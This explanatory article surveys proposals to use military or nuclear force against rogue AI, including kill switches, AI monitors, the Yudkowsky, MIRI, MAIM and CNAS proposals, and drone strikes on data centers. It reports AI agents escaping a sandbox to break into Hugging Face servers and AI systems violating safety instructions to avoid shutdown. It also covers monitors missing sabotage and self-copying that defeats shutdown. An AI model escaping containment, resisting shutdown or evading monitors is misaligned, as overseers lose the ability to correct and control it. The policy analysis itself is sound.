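# Military and nuclear force as a last resort against rogue AI

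## What does using force against a rogue AI mean?

Using force against a rogue AI means seizing or destroying the physical infrastructure it depends on, once nobody can stop it by ordinary means. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The targets could include the computer chips in data centers, the power lines that supply them, and the factories that make more chips. The force could range from sending in soldiers to bombing or, in the most extreme proposals, using a nuclear weapon. Some researchers and strategists have argued that governments should hold such force in reserve.

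### Misaligned, rogue and out of control

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) broadly describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act. It defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act towards a goal on its own with whatever tools it has, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. Developers train an agent on large amounts of data rather than writing its behavior line by line, and the result can differ from what they wanted. A system is misaligned when its goals or behavior differ from what its developers and users intend. Most misalignment is undramatic, as when a chatbot agrees with whatever its users already believe although its makers wanted accurate answers. The company that runs the chatbot can retrain it or take it offline.

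Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend. The system responsible is a rogue AI. The definition covers small events as well as very large ones, but the paper deals only with a system that has spread around the world, or is likely to, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic danger to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. It considers nuclear options only for cases of that size.

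Real incidents have so far been much smaller. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a way out, used exposed credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Gary McGraw, a security researcher, objects to calling such events an escape. In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) he blames a very badly engineered test environment. He may well be right about the cause, but the incident still fits Vermeer's definition, which depends on what the developers intended and whether anyone was in control, not on whether the system had motives of its own.

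Experts also disagree about whether loss of control has already happened, though part of the disagreement is over words. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, found AI systems not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios. By November, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell was saying that significant loss-of-control events were already under way and that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the February assessment concerned systems operating outside anyone's control, whereas Russell was talking about a company that lost control of particular machines for some days. Military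 force is a proposed response to systems outside anyone's control.

### What there is to destroy

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold everything the system learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access can copy the file, and the copy works as well as the original. Blowing up the disk that holds the weights therefore does not destroy the model if another copy exists, and companies ordinarily keep backups.

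Running a model takes specialized chips that multiply the numbers in its weights at enormous speed. A large model needs many chips working together because its weights do not fit in the memory of one. This processing capacity is usually called compute. Unlike weights, chips cannot be copied over a network. Replacements have to be made in a factory, called a fab, then shipped and installed, so destroying the chips at a site does lasting damage to what anyone, human or AI, can run there.

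Chips also need electricity and stop at once without it. But large data centers have batteries and generators, so cutting the line from the grid may not stop the chips until the fuel runs out. When the power returns, the machines can start again with the weights intact. Attacking the cooling plant would also stop the site, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat, and without cooling the processors soon overheat and shut down. The site would stay down until somebody repaired the plant, but most of the chips would probably survive.

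Cutting the network cables leaves the system running but isolated. It can no longer act on the outside world or send its weights elsewhere, and its operators can no longer access it remotely. Vermeer argues that shutting down the whole internet would likewise contain a rogue AI without eradicating it.

The last dependency is people, who replace failed parts, refuel generators and keep the grid running. If they all walked away, a data center would decay over weeks or months. Vermeer posits that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence might be able to survive and function without human maintainers. But today's data centers need them, so an AI confined to present-day infrastructure would undermine itself by harming the people who maintain it.

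A strike on one site stops the computation there, but it stops the AI only if no other copy of its weights can be loaded onto enough working chips to run it.

### The steps from shutdown to nuclear use

The mildest step is for the company to halt its own system. In September 2026 several companies were building emergency stops, which the press calls kill switches. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads its agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe cases. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke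 into Hugging Face. At the time, it did not notice suspicious activity until July 19, six days after the break-in ended.

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has concentrated on the earlier problem of whether an AI monitor notices sabotage at all. It ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times. The monitor missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

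A switch that depends on a monitor fails when the monitor does. The system might also resist being shut down. The United Nations panel notes that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and that leading systems are getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them. It concludes that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that hackers could capture a built-in off switch even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

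How much these doubts matter depends on where the system is running. Vermeer, interviewed by Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but a global one almost impossible. Company switches are local. They act on accounts and servers that the company manages, and have no effect on a copy of the weights on somebody else's machines.

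Control might reach further if it were built into the chips themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should work only with a valid license. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI describes a variant in which each chip stops unless it receives a signal every minute. Either scheme would cover only chips that contain the mechanism and would require coordination among the countries with access to them. Redesigning the chips could take years.

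The next step is to cut the power to the building or the district around it. The company can do this, or the utility can on a government's order, and the power can be restored afterwards. The step after that is seizure, in which police or soldiers enter the site, remove the staff if necessary and disconnect the machines. Seizure is already a use of force, and it requires people who can get inside, but it need not break much and it leaves investigators with the weights and logs.

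A kinetic strike, meaning an attack by physical force, such as with a bomb, missile or drone, can destroy a data center from a distance and stop everything else the site was doing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Ordinary users depended on the Yandex sites too, because the company's cloud services are used throughout Russian life.

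Nuclear weapons are the most extreme option. A nuclear explosion could flatten a data center, but conventional weapons can also destroy a single building. Analysts take more seriously the use of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Its advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the AI system is. Vermeer judges that if authorities do know the location, other measures would probably be better, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region.

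### When force adds anything

If the operator can shut the AI down and is willing to, a military attack would only add damage. A government has reason to use force in a few other situations, and how much force could achieve varies a good deal among them.

The operator may refuse to shut the AI down. In *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*, Rai reports that Jack Clark said most major laboratories can already shut their systems down. But Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are against doing so, because the company would lose business and fall behind its competitors. Clark has asked whether outsiders should verify that the switches work, and a bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would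 use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Even so, a government can use courts and police against an uncooperative company on its own territory, so it would have little need for military force.

The operator may be willing to shut the system down but no longer in control of it, for instance because the system has locked administrators out of their own accounts. Staff who can still enter the building can open the breakers by hand. The state needs to force its way in only if somebody or something keeps them out.

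If the site is in another country or someone is defending it, force could do something that no domestic order can. Using force in another country would also be an attack on that state. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States holds 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. By these estimates, most of that computing power is within reach of an American court order, but for any other government it is in a foreign country with nuclear weapons.

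Finally, the system may be running in many places, as obedient systems often do. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers. Armed forces could in principle hit a number of sites at once without waiting for each owner to agree, but they would need a complete list of the sites, and a system that copies itself could make the list longer. Vermeer left kinetic strikes on power and computing infrastructure out of his study because a first look, which he calls cursory, suggested that they would be hard to scale globally. So bombing looks weakest when a system is running in many places, which is also when switching off its hardware is least likely to be enough.

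No AI incident reported up to late November 2026 had been met with military force. According to a Hindustan Times overview, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organization that tracks such incidents, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The overview describes no armed response to any of them. Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

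Some events in the autumn of 2026 could be confused with the use of force against a rogue AI, but none was an example of it. Ukraine's drones hit data centers, but in a war between states, with no AI out of control. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship because an AI system had led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. In that case, the force would have been used against people because of an AI's error. In November, after outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's guess that AI was responsible, according to The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*. Investigators instead found a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity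 problem, IBTimes UK reported. Mullin's response shows that a government might have to decide whether to use force before it knows whether an AI is involved.

### Preventive and responsive strikes

Discussions of bombing data centers often conflate preventive and responsive strikes, which could hit the same building with the same missile but would differ in most other ways. A preventive strike targets a human-run AI project before a dangerous system exists, while a responsive strike targets a system that is already out of control.

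In a preventive strike, the opponents are people with a government. They can negotiate, and the threat of attack may be enough to change their plans. The site is likely to be a large construction project that is hard to hide, and no AI is trying to stop the attack. But the attacker is killing people and destroying property based on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, or the other side does not believe it, the strike is simply an act of war. A successful strike only delays the project, since its staff and knowledge may survive and the owners can rebuild.

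In a responsive strike, the danger is already present, and the operators, or even the host government, may want the site destroyed. But the AI may have already copied itself, and the forces striking it may rely on networks it can read. Delay is less valuable in this case, because one surviving copy with enough chips may be able to start again. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about such a situation, run four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents that was under way before their meeting started.

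Some cases fall between the definitions. A laboratory might have a system that is clearly dangerous but still under its staff's control, or one that has misbehaved but not spread beyond it. As long as the staff can choose to switch the system off, an attack on the laboratory raises the same problems as a preventive strike, namely whether the attacker's fears are justified and whether a threat or an agreement would have worked instead. Once the staff can no longer switch it off, the question becomes whether the strike would reach every copy that matters.

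## Who has proposed keeping force in reserve?

Most public proposals to use force against dangerous AI concern preventive strikes. The best known comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In March 2023 he argued in TIME magazine that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He therefore wanted governments to stop people from building one, by bombing their data centers if necessary. AI researchers and national security analysts have since proposed other versions, some motivated by quite different fears.

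### Airstrikes on unauthorized data centers

Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down every large cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Governments would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and would lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. These restrictions would apply to governments and armed forces too. States would sign agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad and would track every GPU sold.

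Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the moratorium building a GPU cluster, the other countries should worry less about a shooting war than about a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". By "rogue" he means that the owners defy the moratorium, whether or not they have trained an AI there or lost control of one.

In the same passage, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to make explicit that preventing human extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied on Twitter that he hadn't meant that. He said allied countries should be ready to use conventional weapons to bomb a data center whose AI might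 kill everyone, even if its owner is a nuclear power that threatens to retaliate. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, but he accepts that an airstrike could lead to a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky also wanted the allies to announce the policy well in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a very large GPU cluster could kill everyone, and Russia starts building one and promises to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If Russia expects the allies to back down, but they bomb the cluster because they fear it more than they fear Russia, the result is a war that Russia would have avoided had it known they would attack. Yudkowsky thinks both world wars began because of this kind of uncertainty. His argument requires only that the allies believe the AI is dangerous and will act on that belief, whether or not they are right.

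Critics objected that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed, and called an alliance that declares its intent to strike outsiders extraordinary. As a precedent he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. But no treaty authorized that raid, and governments have never agreed on a standing rule to bomb reactors in countries they distrust. Osirak shows that one government may act alone against a project it fears. Yudkowsky's plan needs much more, an alliance that commits in advance to such strikes. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He offered it because a coalition of nuclear powers could carry it out without the consent of every country, which would be impossible to get.

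Others accused him of calling for violence. He replied that every law ultimately rests on force, that a treaty may lead to deaths through sanctions or war, and that admitting this is more honest than hiding it. But he distinguished lawful force, which states use to uphold a law or treaty, from attacks by private individuals, which he does not endorse.

### Would anyone give in to the threat?

A more serious objection is that the threat would fail and leave everyone worse off. Critics of the TIME article asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping, convinced that AI threatens humanity, threatens to bomb data centers in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The American government would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums from China and anyone else who saw the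 tactic work. It might speed up its AI research in the hope of finding a defense against nuclear weapons, take less care over safety, and hide its data centers where bombs could not reach them. When the deadline passed, China would either back down or risk a nuclear war. The critics argue that the danger from AI would not have fallen in either case.

Yudkowsky envisions a coalition rather than one country acting alone. The critics reply that this changes nothing if a nuclear-armed state refuses to join. That may overstate the problem, because a country facing both the United States and China would have few places left to buy advanced chips. But the coalition would have less influence over Russia than over a small state, and none of this would help if the United States or China refused to join.

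The critics concede that the plan may make sense for someone who is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky is, that AI will otherwise kill everyone. But the dispute is also about how likely the threat is to work. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction, and threatening to bomb it has a one-in-five chance of stopping it. The threat then lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points, which governments would have to weigh against any added risk of nuclear war. If the threat has almost no chance of stopping the project, it achieves almost nothing, even when the project is very dangerous.

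Another objection is that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could use gentler means, such as imposing sanctions, cutting off the supply of chips and spending enormous sums on research into controlling AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about treaties. It assumes that racing states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody build superintelligence if it could trust the others to hold back. Once political leaders understood how dangerous the race was, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty, which would probably not need to be backed by airstrikes.

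This may well be right about leaders who share the fear, but a leader who thinks the danger is small, or that the benefits are worth the risk, has no such reason to hold back. Force would matter mainly against that kind of leader, who is also the most likely to think the threat is a bluff.

### A treaty with military enforcement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the treaty defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Both countries have to take part because neither could stop ASI development alone. The researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch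 up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would be monitored. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times that many operations to train. Inspectors would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

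Under the full draft of the agreement (2025), members would treat any unauthorized development beyond the limits as an attempt to build ASI. This would make force easier to justify, because nobody would have to prove what the builders intended or what their model could do. Members could also bomb a project that would never have produced anything dangerous. The MIRI researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

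Members would have to take several steps before using force, unless time was short. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could call for an inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. On finding a violation, the Council could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Against countries outside the treaty, members would begin with export controls on chips and the machines that make them, then turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions.

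Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks that disable or destroy AI hardware. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. A member could act on credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, was developing or deploying ASI in breach of the rules, or was about to. The draft calls for force to be a last resort and proportionate to the threat. The attacking state would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

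The promise not to retaliate would bind only members, not a nuclear-armed state that stayed outside the treaty, which is the case Yudkowsky's critics worry about most. The Council also decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still invoke the clause that lets each member act on its own evidence, but it would then face much the same choice as without a treaty, between attacking a nuclear power and letting the project go ahead. It would at least know more, since both governments would receive all the monitoring data.

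A state can only act on violations it detects. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which the coalition could trace through the few companies that make them. Even so, the MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies might miss a secret project, especially one inside a military site. The researchers' plan relies partly on whistleblowers, to whom coalition members would offer asylum.

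Progress in training methods would make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs 16 H100s today would need less than one after three years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would in any case be wrong. This is their main reason for banning some AI research as well as large training runs. Military enforcement also depends on the research ban, because armed forces can destroy a few large buildings but could not destroy every computer that had become powerful enough.

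Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that leaving existing chips in place is too lenient. A country that abandoned the treaty could immediately use its chips to develop AI and might finish before anyone intervened. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The MIRI researchers prefer to keep today's AI services running, and they hope strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

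### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They claim that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and they do not count on a treaty. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

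Their argument starts from what a government would fear if a rival were about to build a superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would then threaten everyone's survival, or keep control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Both outcomes are intolerable to the states left behind. According to the passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes, these states would therefore disable the project rather than wait for the rival to turn a superintelligence against them.

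Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to begin with espionage, to learn where a rival is training its models and how far it has got. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training so quietly that the developers would see only a disappointing model. If quiet methods failed, a state could launch open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. Some leaders might then consider kinetic strikes on the data centers, although the three think these would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, a state might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

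Ideally nobody would carry out any of this. Each government would know that its rivals could ruin its project, so it would expect to gain nothing by racing and would hold back. For this to work, governments would have to know roughly which projects would provoke an attack and how a rival would respond to each kind of interference, so that neither side mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments agree on these things in advance. They also want developers to build the largest data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and governments to distinguish projects that could upset the balance of power from ordinary commercial AI. Inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, could reassure a rival without revealing secrets. Projects would also have to stay vulnerable, because a country that no longer feared sabotage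 could race ahead.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* explains that the nuclear standoff holds because the prospect of retaliation discourages each side from striking first. MAIM depends on a willingness to strike first, at a rival that has attacked nobody, because of what its research might produce. A government that struck would have to accept any retaliation, and it would need to judge correctly how close the rival was to succeeding. Governments can see nuclear missiles in flight, but a training run that is about to succeed may look like any other from outside.

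The threat of attack also gives developers a reason to hide, as it does under Yudkowsky's plan. MAIM needs rivals to see enough of each other's work to know when to be alarmed, but a government that expects its enemy to bomb its best data center would be foolish to help the enemy find it. Inspections would only be attractive if both governments believed that openness made an attack less likely, which requires roughly the kind of trust that MAIM was meant to work without.

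Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a description of the position that AI powers are already in, because sabotage is much easier than building a superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads their argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent rivals from racing. Such a forecast can be wrong about what leaders fear or what they would dare to do. A commenter on *on the rationality of deterring asi*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, praises the three for discussing missile strikes on data centers candidly, but complains that they present what they want to happen as inevitable, in what looks like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint seems fair, because deterrence works only if rivals expect sabotage, and a good deal of the effort so far has gone into persuading governments to expect it.

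### Stopping a Chinese breakthrough

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. His recommendation suggests that the threat of intervention is still vague, since rivals can hardly know when the United States would act if its own government needs an exercise to find out.

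Press accounts focused on the most violent option. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers what the United States could do if China were ahead. It could sabotage the leading system by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls kinetic attacks the "final option" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* also quotes his remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The strikes could come before China had built an AGI, or afterwards against the data centers running it. American agencies would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war.

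Stokes's published recommendations are milder than the headlines. He wants an exercise on when to intervene, diplomatic talks with China, better ways to track progress toward AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first. He does not recommend deciding to bomb anything. Still, the exercise would include the possibility of bombing, and Stokes said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures. TechRadar also reports that he treats AGI as inevitable, whereas CNAS says the work analyzes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will come.

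His critics think even planning for this is dangerous. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that striking Chinese data centers because of how someone might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared the talk of strikes to terrorism and warned that such ideas could pass from think tanks into American policy. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would then be entitled to bomb American data centers in self-defense. Under MAIM, China would be likely to try, since each side threatens the other's data centers. Stokes considers the threat from the American side.

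Some of Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for an early strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically give a country dominance, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might not always succeed. If so, the United States would have more time to respond to a Chinese success than the idea of a last chance to bomb suggests. He adds that the arrival of AGI may not be a single event or an observable one, which would leave a president without a clear moment to act.

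Stokes's worry is also quite different from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence will kill everyone no matter who builds it. Stokes lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power, but the military option he discusses is a response to China getting ahead, so the data center he considers bombing might contain a system that does exactly what the Chinese government wants.

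### Preparing to survive instead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the danger comes largely from the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. Drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter military capabilities that an adversary gains from AI. The United States could then live through the transition to AGI without having to win the race or trying to slow anyone down.

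If this worked, it would remove much of the reason for a preventive strike, because a government that expects to survive a rival's success does not need to risk attacking the rival's data centers. It might also make the rival less tempted to attack first, since an attack on resilient infrastructure would achieve less.

The MIRI researchers doubt that societies can adapt in this way. They argue that some AI-enabled weapons, perhaps biological ones, will be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defense eventually wins. They expect a superintelligence to find at least one weapon of this kind. The disagreement depends mostly on how capable the systems will be. Frelinger and Mueller are concerned with adversary states that use advanced AI, and resilience is a sensible preparation for that threat. But resilience might not help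 for long against a superintelligence that acts on its own and can plan humanity's destruction.

Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that an enemy cannot easily disrupt, which would presumably require spare power supplies or backup sites. The same measures could make it harder for a government to shut down a rogue AI running on that infrastructure.

### Who planned for a system already loose?

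None of these proposals contains much of a plan for a system that is already out of control. The MIRI draft comes closest, because it would let members use force against the deployment of ASI as well as its development. But its conditions for ending an attack assume that the opponent is a government or company. The attack stops when the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ceased, when somebody surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides the threat is over. A rogue AI might have no owner who could surrender it, and copies might be running at sites the attacker did not know about.

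Scher and colleagues write that people need to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. If someone has already trained one, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would take more invasive measures than Scher and colleagues' framework contains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider loss of control, but as a reason to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Yudkowsky thinks that once a superintelligence exists, there is nothing left to try.

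Parts of the MIRI plan could still help in an emergency. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and keep every large cluster under inspection, so governments would already have something close to a target list for a responsive strike. Its members would also have discussed attacks on data centers with one another, although the draft does not provide for a joint strike on many countries at once. Vermeer's RAND study of options such as electromagnetic pulse begins with the emergency already under way.

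| Proposal | Who would strike | What they would strike | Trigger | Weapons | Preventive or responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, TIME article and clarifications (2023) | A coalition that includes nuclear powers | Unauthorized data centers, including those in non-signatory countries | A country builds a large GPU cluster in defiance of the ban | Conventional airstrikes; no nuclear first use, but acceptance of some risk of nuclear war | Preventive |
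| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Any member of a coalition led by the United States and China | AI hardware and facilities, in member or non-member states | Credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying ASI in breach of the treaty, or is about to | Sanctions and other pressure first, then cyberattack, seizure or military attack | Preventive; the wording on deployment could cover some responsive strikes |
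| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, MAIM (2025) | Rival states, each acting for itself | A rival's AI project, its data centers and their power supply | A rival makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance | Espionage, covert sabotage and open cyberattack, then possibly kinetic strikes | Preventive |
| Stokes, for CNAS | The United States | Chinese AGI systems and the data centers that train and run them | China is close to AGI or reaches it first | Infiltration or cyberattack, with conventional bombs and missiles as the final option | Preventive; strikes after China has AGI would hit a system still under human control |
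| Frelinger and Mueller, AGI Rideout | Nobody, as part of the strategy | Nothing | None | Resilience and defenses against AI-enabled attack | Neither |

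## Would bombing data centers stop it?

Bombing can put a data center out of action for many months, as Iranian drones did to Amazon data centers in 2026. But to stop a rogue AI, an attacker would also have to hit every other place where it was running or could soon start again. There may be many such places, because running a trained model can take far fewer chips than training it did.

### Iran's attack on Amazon

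The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American military bases, and on 1 March its drones attacked data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. This was probably the first deliberate air attack on data centers in a war, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

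AWS first announced only that "objects" had struck one of its buildings in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and caused a fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators while they fought the fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. An internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider gives a slightly different account, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. It lists one direct hit in Dubai, an indirect hit with a smaller fire at a second building, and local network trouble at a third.

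In the building that took the direct hit, 14 racks of rented servers were out of operation and the attack had affected five more. Large data centers hold hundreds of racks or more, so the explosion itself may have wrecked only a small share of the computers. But the building had serious structural damage, its cooling had failed, and firefighting water had run inside.

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that losing a single data center would matter relatively little to Amazon, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work. The strikes went further, impairing two of the three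 UAE zones at once and one zone in Bahrain. The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services were also disrupted because they depended on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

Rented servers, file storage and databases all failed. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three large Emirati banks and two payment companies that reported outages. The ride-hailing and food-delivery service Careem also went down, but it moved its systems to another AWS region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully recovered. Kong, a software company, was moving its Gulf services from the UAE to Bahrain by 2 March, according to its status page, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Some banks, hospitals and public agencies could not move their systems abroad because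 the law required them to keep their data inside the country.

Bahrain was a poor refuge. Drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again on 24 March, and in April a second zone failed, which took the whole region offline. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could independently verify the claim, according to *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026), and by then the region had been out of service for about three months.

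In the spring, AWS expected repairs to take several months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* noted that a chip shortage could slow them further and that starting work was risky while the fighting might resume. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route into the Gulf, also made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in.

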